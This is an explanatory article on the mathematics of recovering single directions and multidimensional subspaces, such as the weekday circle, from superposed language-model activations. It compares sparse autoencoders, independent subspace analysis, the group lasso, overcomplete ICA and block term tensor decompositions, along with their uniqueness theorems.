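# Recovering Subspaces from Superposed Activations: Overcomplete Dictionaries and Unknown Groups

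## What do the classical methods assume, and what does superposition change?

At each layer, and for each position in the input, a neural network computes a vector of $d$ numbers called the activation. In a large language model, $d$ is in the thousands. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers trained networks, try to find which properties of the input an activation encodes and which part of the $d$-dimensional space represents each property. Subspace recovery is the version of this task in which a property may occupy either a single direction or a small multidimensional subspace, such as a plane.

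Researchers in signal processing and statistics studied closely related problems long before anyone applied this task to language models. Independent subspace analysis finds groups of related components in mixed signals, and the group lasso picks out whole groups of coefficients in a regression. Both methods have well-developed theory, but activations do not seem to meet the conditions of either.

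### Directions and superposition

Most interpretability work starts from the linear representation hypothesis. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) gives a version in which networks represent meaningful concepts, or features, as directions in activation space. Under this version, an activation is a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature present in the input. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the claim that an activation is such a sum from the claim that a linear map can recover each feature's value from it.

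If all directions had to be orthogonal, a layer could hold at most $d$ features. The superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022, is that networks store many more than $d$ features along directions that are only nearly orthogonal. These features interfere with one another, but the interference stays low because few features are active on any one input.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features in two dimensions, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. When the neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the activation is the sum of their directions, and its projection onto each of those directions is 1.31 instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference from the other active feature and equals the cosine of the 72° angle between them. The projections onto the other three directions are negative (−0.5, −0.5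 and −1.62), so a readout that sets negative values to zero is correct for those three features. The readout fails if features 1 and 3 are active instead. Their sum points exactly along direction 2, so the projection is 0.62 onto direction 2, whose feature is inactive, but only 0.19 onto directions 1 and 3.

How much a layer can hold therefore depends on the readout as well as the geometry. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which two features share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder that zeroes negative values recovers both almost perfectly, whereas every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. All of this concerns toy models. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

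### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, the obvious response is dictionary learning: look for a set of directions, or atoms, such that a few of them suffice to rebuild each activation. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the version in common use. It is a small two-layer network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder computes $m$ coefficients, usually with $m$ much larger than $d$, and its decoder uses them to weight $m$ atoms $a_i$:

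$$c_i(x)=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+r_i),\qquad \hat x=a_0+\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i(x)\,a_i .$$

One unit with its decoder direction is a latent. In the form that Templeton and colleagues use, training minimises the average over activations of

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i(x)\,\|a_i\| .$$

The left-hand term measures the reconstruction error. The $\ell_1$ penalty pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, and the factor $\|a_i\|$ stops the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the atoms. The encoder is amortised, meaning it produces the code in one pass instead of solving a new optimisation problem for every input.

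Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they were never active over a sample of ten million tokens.

The penalty in this loss counts each latent separately, and no other term groups them, so the result is a flat dictionary, a collection of ungrouped single directions. This design is right if features are single directions.

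### Why the days of the week need a plane

Some features appear not to be one-dimensional. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the seven days of the week around a circle in calendar order. A line cannot represent this cycle, because placing the days in order from Monday to Sunday puts Sunday farthest from Monday, the day that follows it.

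If the days are numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and placed on a circle, day $k$ is at $(\cos 2\pi k/7,\ \sin 2\pi k/7)$. Neither coordinate is much use alone, because the cosine is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, and the sine puts Monday between Thursday and Friday.

A two-dimensional feature cannot always be split into two one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues call a multidimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or form a mixture, in which one part stays at zero on a share of the inputs. Their example of independent parts is the latitude and longitude of a place, and their example of a mixture is the breed of a dog, with one direction per breed. A circle does not split in either way, because the cosine fixes the sine up to its sign and no rotation removes that dependence.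 Independent subspace analysis uses only the independence half of this test, under which a subspace is irreducible if its component does not divide further into independent parts.

A feature can occupy a plane without varying continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, studied the same circle in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the weekdays behave as seven discrete states, with nothing meaningful on the arcs between them. Moving an activation halfway towards the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A strict reading of the mixture condition would make even seven exact points reducible, because a line can always pass through two of them. The graded version that Engels and colleagues apply to real data suits this case better, because it measures the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band. Either way, the seven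 states take up two dimensions, and a method that looks only for single directions has no unit that corresponds to "day of the week".

### One model for both

To make room for such features, replace each direction by a small subspace. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, and Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, write down nearly the same model:

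$$x=\sum_{g\in S}V_g z_g+\varepsilon,\qquad S\subseteq\{1,\dots,G\},\quad |S|\le s\ll G .$$

Here $x$ is one activation in $d$ dimensions. Each of the $G$ features has a block $V_g$, a $d\times b$ matrix whose orthonormal columns, called atoms, span the feature's subspace. The vector $z_g$ holds the activation's $b$ coordinates in that subspace, $S$ is the support (the list of active blocks), and $\varepsilon$ is noise. For the weekdays, $b=2$. Setting $b=1$ recovers the linear representation hypothesis, except that an SAE's coefficients are by convention never negative. If blocks differ in size, $b$ becomes $b_g$.

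The individual columns of a block have no meaning of their own. For any rotation $Q$ of the $b$ coordinates, $V_gz_g=(V_gQ)(Q^{\top}z_g)$, so every rotated basis describes the activation equally well. Fel and colleagues conclude that a penalty on the code should depend on a block only through the length $\|z_g\|$. The unit to recover is the subspace, because no atom within it is more correct than another.

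The model assumes that each feature lies in a low-dimensional subspace. This is stronger than assuming that the feature has low intrinsic dimension. A curve has one intrinsic dimension but can span many dimensions of the surrounding space, and $b$ must count the dimensions it spans. The weekday circle therefore needs $b=2$, although a single angle specifies each point on it. Fel and colleagues treat the whole model as a hypothesis about activations, not as an exact description of them.

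Let $V=[V_1,\dots,V_G]$ be the matrix of all blocks side by side, with $d$ rows and $Gb$ columns. The dictionary is complete if $Gb=d$ and $V$ is invertible, and overcomplete if $Gb>d$. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same criterion for superposition, that the dimensions of the subspaces add up to more than $d$. With $d=1{,}000$ and 5,000 planes, $V$ has 10,000 columns, and the codes that $V$ maps to zero form a space of at least 9,000 dimensions. Adding any of these codes to the true one leaves $x$ unchanged. Sparsity may still single out the true code, since if 50 planes are active, they span at most 100 of the 1,000 dimensions.

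### What the two classical methods take and return

Independent subspace analysis uses only many samples of a mixed signal. It models the signal as $x=Vz$, where $V$ is square and invertible. The groups $z_1,\dots,z_G$ are statistically independent of one another, but the coordinates within a group may depend on each other. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* compares this to a party where separate groups discuss unrelated topics, so speakers respond to others in their own group but not to other groups. The method recovers the inverse of $V$, and with it the subspaces and the components, up to the order of the groups and the choice of basis within each. In *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, Cardoso (1998) restated ordinary independent component analysis, in which every group has size one, as a search for one-dimensional subspaces.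 He then extended it to subspaces of higher dimension and demonstrated the method on electrocardiogram signals. In *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features*, Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000) applied a version with groups of a preset size to natural images. They maximised the independence of the lengths of the projections onto the subspaces and obtained features that respond to a pattern regardless of its phase, much as complex cells in the visual cortex do. Under mild conditions the answer is unique, but the proofs use the invertibility of $V$.

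The group lasso starts much further along. Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, had regressions in mind where one explanatory factor enters as several columns, for instance a categorical variable with one column per level. The analyst already has the columns and knows which of them belong together. Carried over to activations, the columns are the dictionary, and the method takes one activation $x$ and returns the code that minimises

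$$\tfrac12\Big\|x-\sum_{g=1}^{G}V_gz_g\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_{g=1}^{G}\sqrt{b_g}\,\|z_g\| .$$

In the solution, each block's code depends on the residual left by the other blocks, projected onto the subspace of block $g$. If this projection is no longer than $\lambda\sqrt{b_g}$, the whole block is zero; otherwise its code is the projection, shortened by that amount. Unlike in the ordinary lasso, which uses an $\ell_1$ penalty, the choice of basis within a block does not matter. For a block with coordinates (3, 4), the $\ell_1$ penalty is 7, but it falls to 5 if the basis is rotated so that one atom aligns with the block's vector. The length $\|z_g\|$ is 5 in both cases.

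Superposition breaks a different assumption in each method. Independent subspace analysis needs to invert $V$, but a matrix with more columns than rows has no inverse, so we could not compute $z$ from $x$ by linear algebra even if we knew $V$ exactly. The group lasso's objective is still well defined when $V$ is overcomplete, but the method needs $V$ and the grouping as inputs, and we don't know either for a trained network.

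The two methods also rely on different properties of the code: independent subspace analysis uses independence, and the group lasso uses sparsity. Neither property implies the other. Two features that are never active together can both be very sparse, yet they are strongly dependent because the presence of one rules out the other. Independent subspace analysis can handle components that are independent and always active, but the group lasso then has no inactive groups to set to zero.

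### Three problems under one name

"Recovering the features" can refer to three separate problems, and a guarantee for one of them says little about the others.

In the code problem, the dictionary and its grouping into blocks are known, and the task is to find which blocks are active in a given activation and with what coordinates. Fel and colleagues show that, if each block is switched on independently with a fixed probability and its coordinates are then uniform over a ball, the most probable code minimises the squared error plus a fixed penalty per active block. Finding the best set of active blocks exactly is NP-hard in general. The group lasso makes the problem tractable by replacing the count of active blocks with a sum of the lengths of their coordinate vectors.

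The dictionary problem is harder because both the codes and the subspaces are unknown. Given many activations and the block size $b$, the analyst tries to recover $V_1,\dots,V_G$ up to their order and the choice of basis within each. Independent subspace analysis with a preset group size solves this for a complete dictionary. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, normally assumes a known dictionary, though it is often cited in this context. Shi and colleagues note that the features of a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them from activations or weights. For $b=1$, an SAE addresses the code and dictionary problems together, using its encoder for the codes and its decoder for the dictionary.

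The remaining problem is grouping the atoms, which means finding how many blocks there are, how large each is, and which atoms belong to each. Suppose four orthonormal atoms form two true blocks, $\{a_1,a_2\}$ and $\{a_3,a_4\}$, but an analyst groups them as $\{a_1,a_3\}$ and $\{a_2,a_4\}$. When both blocks are available, the wrong grouping reconstructs every activation exactly as the true one does. The mistake is visible only when one true feature is active without the other, because the wrong grouping then needs two blocks instead of one. If the two features always occur together, only the statistical dependence between coordinates can reveal the true grouping.

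Goodness of fit cannot determine the block size $b$ either. Fel and colleagues found that reconstruction improves steadily as $b$ grows, so choosing by fit would always select the largest block. For complete dictionaries, Theis's *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* drops the preset size and requires only that each component be irreducible. A similar approach may or may not work for overcomplete dictionaries.

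### Three planes in four dimensions

The smallest example with two-dimensional features in superposition, and with subspaces that meet only at the origin, consists of three planes in four-dimensional space. Two such planes fill the space exactly, since $2+2=4$. The third brings the total to six, and the dictionary is overcomplete. A symmetric choice, with $I$ the $2\times2$ identity matrix, is

$$V_1=\begin{pmatrix}I\\ 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad V_2=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12 I\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}I\end{pmatrix},\qquad V_3=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12 I\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}I\end{pmatrix}.$$

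For every pair of planes, the largest overlap (inner product) between a unit vector in one and a unit vector in the other is ½. The three planes each carry one two-dimensional feature, say the day of the week, the month and the hour. The questions that follow use these planes as a test case.

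## Why is independent subspace analysis unique when the basis is complete?

The uniqueness proof for independent subspace analysis builds on the proof for ordinary independent component analysis (ICA). The ICA model is $x=As$, where $A$ is an unknown invertible $d\times d$ matrix and the entries of $s$, the sources, are independent. Comon proved in 1994 that the distribution of $x$ determines $A$ up to the order and scale of its columns, provided at most one source is Gaussian.

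The Gaussian exception is necessary because two independent Gaussian sources with equal variance have a round joint density, so rotating them gives two independent Gaussians again. Forré (2026) points out in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that every rotation is therefore compatible with the data.

### Why non-Gaussian sources cannot hide

The Darmois–Skitovich theorem, from 1953, shows that only Gaussians behave like this. Take independent sources $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and two weighted sums of them,

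$$y_1=\sum_i\alpha_i s_i,\qquad y_2=\sum_i\beta_i s_i .$$

If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent, every source with a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian. Two sums that share a non-Gaussian source are therefore dependent, even if they are uncorrelated. For example, if two fair coins are each worth $+1$ or $-1$, their sum and difference are uncorrelated, but the difference must be 0 when the sum is 2.

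*Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (Garrote-López and Stephenson, 2024) gives the full proof. Let $\psi_i(t)=\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{\mathrm{i}ts_i}$ be the logarithm of the characteristic function of source $s_i$. Independence of $y_1$ and $y_2$ means that $\sum_i\psi_i(\alpha_it+\beta_iu)$ equals a function of $t$ plus a function of $u$. We can remove one term of the sum by shifting $t$ and $u$ together so that the term's argument stays fixed, then subtracting the original equation from the shifted one. Repeating this shows that each shared $\psi_i$ is a polynomial, and by a theorem of Marcinkiewicz, only Gaussian and constant variables have a polynomial log-characteristic function.

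Comon's result follows. After the data is rescaled to unit covariance, any two solutions differ by an orthogonal matrix. Unless that matrix only reorders the sources and flips signs, at least two of its columns have more than one non-zero entry. Each of those columns corresponds to a source that contributes to at least two independent outputs, so that source must be Gaussian. This contradicts the theorem's assumption that at most one source is Gaussian.

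### Independent groups alone are not enough

For groups, it is trivial to find an invertible $W$ that turns $x$ into independent groups of coordinates, because a single group containing all $d$ coordinates always qualifies. Even when the data contain several independent groups, merging any two of them preserves independence between the groups.

One remedy is to fix the group size $k$ in advance. Theis (2004) proved uniqueness for independent groups in *Uniqueness of complex and multidimensional independent component analysis*, using a vector version of the Darmois–Skitovich theorem due to Ghurye and Olkin. But fixed-size results apply only to data that consist of independent groups of size $k$. On other data, an algorithm finds groups that are "as independent as possible", and the result depends on the algorithm and its measure of independence.

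In 2006, Theis replaced the fixed group size with irreducibility. A vector $y$ is an independent component of $x$ if some invertible change of coordinates turns $x$ into $y$ and a remainder independent of $y$. A random vector is irreducible if it has no independent component of lower dimension. Every $x$ can be decomposed into irreducible groups by splitting it until no group can be split further.

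With sparse features, this criterion groups more features together than one might expect. Engels and colleagues use latitude and longitude as an example of independent parts. Suppose the two are independent when a text mentions a place and both zero otherwise. Then they are dependent over all inputs, because a zero latitude nearly guarantees a zero longitude, and this dependence makes the pair irreducible. Two mutually exclusive features also form a single component. The groups in independent subspace analysis are therefore defined by statistical dependence and need not match what a person would call one concept.

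### The theorem

Let $x$ be a random vector with finite covariance and no Gaussian independent component. Then an invertible $W$ exists with

$$Wx=(z_1,\dots,z_G),$$

where the $z_g$ are independent and irreducible. If another invertible matrix gives independent irreducible groups $z'_1,\dots,z'_{G'}$, then $G'=G$ and, after reordering,

$$z'_g=L_gz_g\quad\text{with every }L_g\text{ invertible.}$$

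The theorem therefore leaves only the order of the groups and an invertible map within each group undetermined. In terms of $V=W^{-1}$, it determines the span of each block $V_g$ but not the basis within it.

The theorem also fixes $G$ and the dimensions $b_1,\dots,b_G$, so we don't have to specify the grouping in advance. If the data contain two planes and a line, no valid analysis will yield five lines, or a plane and a three-dimensional subspace. This is the property we would most like to keep for activations.

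Theis gave only a sketch of the uniqueness proof in 2006. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007) still described a general proof as an open question, and sketched one with no restriction on group sizes. The journal version, *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* (Gutch and Theis, 2012), proves the result for any random vector with finite covariance.

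Theis showed that when some components are Gaussian, the non-Gaussian groups are still unique, but the Gaussian part as a whole is unique only up to an invertible map. Theis, Kawanabe and Müller (2011) proved in *Uniqueness of Non-Gaussianity-Based Dimension Reduction* that the split between the Gaussian and non-Gaussian parts is unique exactly when the non-Gaussian subspace has the smallest possible dimension.

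Sparse features satisfy this condition. A feature that is exactly zero on a positive share of inputs cannot contain a Gaussian component, since a Gaussian takes any single value with probability zero. The model for activations also adds noise $\varepsilon$ in every dimension. For one-dimensional sources and a matrix with linearly independent columns, Forré proves that the sources remain identifiable under Gaussian noise of any covariance, as long as no independent Gaussian part can be split off from the sources. Sources that are often exactly zero meet that requirement too.

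### Where the argument needs an inverse

The test case of three planes in four dimensions becomes complete if we drop the third plane. Write $x=(p,q)$, with two coordinates in each half. Inverting $[V_1,V_2]$ gives

$$z_1=p-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\,q,\qquad z_2=\tfrac{2}{\sqrt3}\,q .$$

**Sources as functions of the data.** These formulas are the first use of the inverse. They also let us compare two candidate solutions. If $x=Vz=V'z'$, then $z'=Mz$ with $M=V'^{-1}V$, so each group in $z'$ is a linear combination of the groups in $z$. The rest of the proof is about $M$.

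When the third plane is included again, the same formulas return $z_1-z_3$ and $z_2+z_3$, because $V_3=V_2-V_1$. Both outputs contain $z_3$, so by the vector version of the Darmois–Skitovich theorem they are dependent unless $z_3$ is Gaussian.

**Whitening.** Next, we whiten $x$ by rescaling it to unit covariance, which requires the theorem's assumption of finite covariance. We may also give each group unit covariance, because we can choose the linear map within it freely. If $V$ is invertible, the whitened matrix is then orthogonal. By Forré's count, this reduces the number of unknowns from $d^2$ to $d(d-1)/2$, or from 16 to 6 in four dimensions. The two planes, which overlap by ½ before whitening, are orthogonal afterwards.

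With all three planes, whitening does not make the planes orthogonal. If the groups have unit covariance, the covariance of $x$ is $VV^{\top}=\tfrac32I$, so whitening only shrinks the data by a constant factor, and every pair of planes still overlaps by ½. The whitened matrix has orthonormal rows, but its six columns can't be orthonormal because they lie in only four dimensions.

**Ruling out mixtures.** It remains to show that $M$ sends each old group to exactly one new group. We divide $M$ into blocks that match the groups. If an old group enters two new groups through invertible blocks, the vector version of Darmois–Skitovich makes it Gaussian. The harder case is a block that is neither zero nor invertible, which passes on only part of a group. Theis handles this case by taking the components in order of dimension. In the key lemma, an irreducible component of dimension $m$ is a linear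 combination of an irreducible group of the same dimension and a smaller group. Irreducibility forces the $m\times m$ block on the larger group to be invertible, and a factorisation of the characteristic function then shows that the smaller group contributes nothing.

The theorem still applies to superposed data, because it covers any random vector with finite covariance, but the decomposition it gives is then of little use. Consider three non-Gaussian sources along three different directions in a plane. To split $x$, we need two independent linear readouts. Each readout can be zero on at most one of the three directions, so at least one source contributes to both, and by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem the readouts cannot be independent. The whole plane is therefore a single irreducible component. Recovering the three directions inside it is the task of overcomplete ICA, which needs other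 arguments.

### Finding the blocks and their sizes

Uniqueness guarantees that there is one answer but does not produce it. Theis's algorithm looks for it in the fourth-order cumulants of the whitened data,

$$\kappa_{ijkl}=\mathbb{E}[x_ix_jx_kx_l]-\mathbb{E}[x_ix_j]\mathbb{E}[x_kx_l]-\mathbb{E}[x_ix_k]\mathbb{E}[x_jx_l]-\mathbb{E}[x_ix_l]\mathbb{E}[x_jx_k],$$

for data with mean zero. In the coordinates of the true groups, a cumulant is zero whenever its indices come from two different groups. Fixing $k$ and $l$ gives a $d\times d$ matrix, and suitable combinations give a set of matrices $C_1,\dots,C_K$ that share one structure:

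$$C_i=E\,D_i\,E^{\top},\qquad D_i\text{ block diagonal},\quad E\text{ orthogonal}.$$

The search for $E$ is called joint block diagonalisation. The orthogonal form again requires $V$ to be invertible. If $V$ had more columns than rows, the block-diagonal matrices would be larger than the $C_i$, so no change of coordinates could turn the $C_i$ into them.

The days of the week give an example of a two-dimensional block. If the seven days are equally frequent and evenly spaced on a circle of radius $\sqrt2$, each coordinate has unit variance, with $\kappa_{1111}=\kappa_{2222}=-1.5$ and $\kappa_{1122}=-0.5$. Independent coordinates would have $\kappa_{1122}=0$, but these values are the same in every rotated basis, so no rotation makes the two coordinates independent.

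*Solving General Joint Block Diagonalization Problem via Linearly Independent Eigenvectors* (2017) calls the problem general joint block diagonalisation when the number and size of the groups are unknown. The goal is then to find as many blocks as possible, since a single $d\times d$ block always works. With finitely many samples, the entries that should be zero are never exactly zero, so one must choose a threshold below which they count as zero.

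Theis's procedure diagonalises the matrices as far as possible, as if every source were one-dimensional, and then permutes the columns until the remaining non-zero entries form blocks. In a test with 100 noisy $40\times40$ matrices, it correctly found ten blocks of sizes between 1 and 6. It did less well when it had to estimate the matrices from 10,000 samples of a ten-dimensional mixture with groups of sizes 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. It split one of the two-dimensional sources into two one-dimensional ones, and the result was quite sensitive to the threshold. The theorem shows that the exact distribution determines the group sizes, but it doesn't guarantee that they can be recovered from a sample.

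The procedure also depends on the conjecture that diagonalising the matrices as far as possible finds the blocks. Theis proved that suitable block solutions are local optima of the diagonalisation problem, but other optima may exist. *Identification of Matrix Joint Block Diagonalization* (Cai and Li, 2020) avoids the conjecture. Its method reduces the matrices to the subspace that the data occupy, then solves for a matrix $X$ with $C_iX=X^{\top}C_i$ for every $i$. When the block decomposition is unique, $X$ cannot mix blocks, and within a block its eigenvalues are all one real number or one complex-conjugate pair. $X$ can be chosen so that different blocks have different eigenvalues, and sorting by eigenvalue then reveals the blocks and their sizes. The guarantee extends to noisy matrices under suitable assumptions. It also covers rectangular mixing matrices, but only those with linearly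 independent columns, which excludes superposition.

Cai and Li also give exact conditions for uniqueness: no block may split further, which is essentially irreducibility, and no transformation that mixes two blocks may leave every matrix unchanged. The second condition fails in their $4\times4$ example, where both blocks are $2\times2$ with a zero in the top-left corner and, within each matrix, share the same off-diagonal entry. A finite set of matrices can therefore fail to determine the blocks uniquely even when the full distribution does.

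### How far can independence be relaxed?

Full independence between groups constrains cumulants of every order. Garrote-López and Stephenson study partitioned ICA, where the analyst knows the groups, using whitened data and cumulants of only one order $r\ge3$. They assume that the cumulant tensor is generic except for zeros wherever the indices span more than one group, and that each block of the mixing matrix is either zero or of full rank. The mixing matrix is then unique up to a permutation of the groups and a rotation within each.

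The assumption about the blocks is strong because it concerns the unknown matrix itself. The counterexample has two pairs of coordinates and uses third-order cumulants. If we rotate each pair by 45°, its mixed third-order cumulants vanish, so at this order each pair looks like two separate parts. An orthogonal matrix can then exchange one part of the first pair with one part of the second without changing the pattern of zeros. So a group can be irreducible as a distribution and still look reducible at one order. The weekdays are a harder case, because all their third-order cumulants are zero.

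*Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) weakens the independence assumption for one-dimensional sources. It requires only pairwise mean independence, meaning that knowing one source does not change the expected value of another, so $\mathbb{E}(s_i\mid s_j)=\mathbb{E}(s_i)$ for all $i\ne j$. For sufficiently general sources, this still determines an invertible $A$ up to the order and scale of its columns. The assumption can be weakened little further, because if even one of these equalities fails, a cumulant tensor of any one order generically no longer determines $A$. This is consistent with the subspace theorem, which allows arbitrary dependence within a group but recovers only the group's span.

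Under pairwise mean independence, "sufficiently general" excludes more than Gaussian sources. For example, a uniform distribution on a square has independent coordinates along its sides, but its coordinates along the diagonals are also pairwise mean independent, so pairwise mean independence does not determine a unique basis. At third order, at most one source may have a zero cumulant. At fourth order, all the sources' cumulants must differ, so two sources with the same distribution cannot be separated.

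For features that turn on together or exclude each other, the weaker condition helps only if their signs are balanced. Ribot and colleagues show that the condition holds for sources of the form $s_i=\sigma_i\varepsilon_i$, where the magnitudes $\sigma_i$ may depend on one another but the zero-mean factors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent of each other and of the magnitudes. Two mutually exclusive features with symmetric positive and negative values fit this form. If their coefficients are never negative, as in a sparse autoencoder, the condition fails because the expected value of one feature drops to zero when the other is active.

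## Does independence still identify the subspaces when the basis is overcomplete?

Independence still identifies single directions when the basis is overcomplete. Eriksson and Koivunen showed in 2004 that if the sources are independent and none is Gaussian, the distribution of $x=As$ determines the columns of $A$, up to order and scale, exactly when no two columns are parallel, however many columns there are. For example, linear readouts cannot separate three such sources that lie along three different lines in a plane, but the distribution of $x$ still determines the lines.

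The proof never inverts $A$. Independence turns the log-characteristic function of $x$ into a sum, $\sum_j\psi_j(a_j\cdot u)$, for any number of columns $a_j$. Suppose another dictionary gives the same distribution and none of its columns is parallel to $a_1$. The difference between the two sums is then zero for all $u$ near the origin, and the shifting argument behind the Darmois–Skitovich theorem applies. Shifting $u$ perpendicular to another column $a_k$ removes the $a_k$ term but can keep the $a_1$ term, because the two columns are not parallel. Once only the $a_1$ term is left, source 1 must be Gaussian.

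### One Gaussian source

*Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) proves that, with exactly one Gaussian source, a matrix $A$ without parallel columns is identifiable if and only if the span of the matrices $a_1a_1^{\top},\dots,a_Ja_J^{\top}$ contains no other matrix of the form $bb^{\top}$. The condition involves only second powers because a Gaussian's cumulants above order two are zero, so its direction appears only in the covariance.

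Their smallest counterexample has the columns (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Let $s_1,s_2$ be exponential variables and $r_1,r_2$ standard Gaussians, all independent, and let

$$x=(s_1+r_1+r_2,\;\;s_2+2r_2).$$

We can write $x$ with $s_1$ along (1,0), $s_2-r_1+r_2$ along (0,1) and the Gaussian $r_1+r_2$ along (1,1). We can also write it with $s_1+r_1$ along (1,0), $s_2$ along (0,1) and the Gaussian $r_2$ along (1,2). The sources are independent in both cases, so we cannot tell from the data whether the third direction is (1,1) or (1,2).

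Wang and Seigal prove that identifiability holds for a generic matrix, meaning all matrices outside a set of measure zero, with up to $d(d-1)/2$ sources. At $d=768$, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, that is 294,528 sources, and the result no longer holds with one more.

This number does not cap the number of features. In the counterexample, both readings give the same columns for the two non-Gaussian sources and differ only in the Gaussian one. Forré proves more generally that if $x$ is an overcomplete mixture of non-Gaussian sources plus Gaussian noise of any covariance, the columns of the non-Gaussian sources are still unique. Features that are often exactly zero are non-Gaussian, so the only requirement for them is that no two directions coincide.

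### Knowing the directions does not give the codes

An overcomplete $V$ has no inverse, so identifying it does not recover the sources, as Wang and Seigal point out. In the example of three planes in four dimensions, $V_3=V_2-V_1$, so adding $(c,-c,c)$ to the code $(z_1,z_2,z_3)$ leaves $x$ unchanged for any two-dimensional vector $c$. So even if all three planes are known exactly, each activation has a two-dimensional family of possible codes. Knowing the distribution of each $z_g$ would make some of these codes more probable than others, but independence does not guarantee that these distributions can be identified. Forré's theorem determines each source's characteristic function near the origin only up to a factor $e^{g(t)}$, where $g$ is a polynomial. When the columns are linearly independent, $g$ has degree at most two, so only a shift and some Gaussian noise remain undetermined. The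 theorem gives no such bound for an overcomplete matrix.

Overcomplete independent component analysis therefore recovers the dictionary (the mixing matrix) but not the codes. In *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP*, Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues (2019) estimate only the mixing matrix and suggest using dictionary-learning methods for the codes. Those methods need an additional assumption, usually sparsity.

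### Subspaces as terms of a tensor

For a scalar $y$ with mean zero, the fourth cumulant is $\kappa_4(y)=\mathbb E\,y^4-3(\mathbb E\,y^2)^2$. The fourth-order cumulant tensor of $x$ holds the same information as the function $u\mapsto\kappa_4(u\cdot x)$, which is a polynomial of degree four in $u$. If $x=\sum_gV_gz_g$ with independent blocks, then

$$\kappa_4(u\cdot x)=\sum_{g=1}^{G}\kappa_4\big((V_g^{\top}u)\cdot z_g\big),$$

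because cumulants add over independent variables. Each term depends on $u$ only through the $b$ numbers $V_g^{\top}u$. Written as a tensor, the term is a small $b\times b\times b\times b$ core, the cumulant tensor of $z_g$, carried into $d$ dimensions by $V_g$. Gaussian noise contributes nothing.

A sum of this kind is a block term decomposition, which De Lathauwer introduced in 2008. It generalises the usual decomposition of a tensor into rank-one terms, where each term lives on a single direction. In the general type, every term is a small core tensor multiplied by a matrix along each axis, as it is here. The $(L,L,1)$ type is simpler and much better studied. It applies to a three-way array, which we can picture as a stack of matrices, and each term is one matrix $E_g$ of rank $L$ repeated through the stack with varying weights:

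$$T(i,j,k)=\sum_g E_g(i,j)\,c_g(k).$$

Activations from several text corpora could produce an $(L,L,1)$ stack if the features occur with different frequencies in each corpus but otherwise behave alike. If the blocks are uncorrelated and have mean zero, the covariance matrix of corpus $k$ is $\sum_gc_g(k)\,V_g\Sigma_gV_g^{\top}$, where $\Sigma_g$ is the covariance of block $g$ when it is active and $c_g(k)$ is its frequency. *Subspace Clustering of Subspaces* (Karakasis and Sidiropoulos, 2025) uses a similar symmetric form whose terms are projection matrices. In that setting, uniqueness means that any two decompositions have the same column spaces, which is what subspace recovery requires.

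### Which uniqueness theorems permit superposition?

The most widely used condition is De Lathauwer's. Under this condition, an $(L,L,1)$ decomposition is unique if the column spaces of the $E_g$ are linearly independent, their row spaces are too, and no two weight vectors $c_g$ are parallel (Rontogiannis, Kofidis and Giampouras, 2020, *Block-Term Tensor Decomposition*). Linear independence requires $\sum_gb_g\le d$, so the theorem does not cover superposition, where the sum exceeds $d$.

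*On Partial and Generic Uniqueness of Block Term Tensor Decompositions* (Yang, 2013) uses algebraic geometry to find conditions for general tensors, meaning all those outside a lower-dimensional exceptional set. The table gives these conditions for a stack of $d\times d$ matrices.

| Result | Condition | Conclusion | Can $\sum_g b_g$ exceed $d$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Lathauwer | independent column and row spaces, no parallel weights | unique | no |
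| Yang, many terms | $\sum_gb_g\le d$, at least two matrices | unique | no |
| Yang, two terms | $G=2$, at least two matrices | unique | yes, if the two subspaces overlap |
| Yang, finite version | $\binom{d}{b_{\max}}\ge G$, at least two matrices | finitely many decompositions | yes |

Yang's results also require that the terms have fewer free parameters in total than the tensor has entries. For three planes in four dimensions, this holds for a stack of three or more matrices, and $\binom42=6$ is at least 3, so a general stack of this kind has only finitely many decompositions. There may still be more than one, but they cannot form a continuous family.

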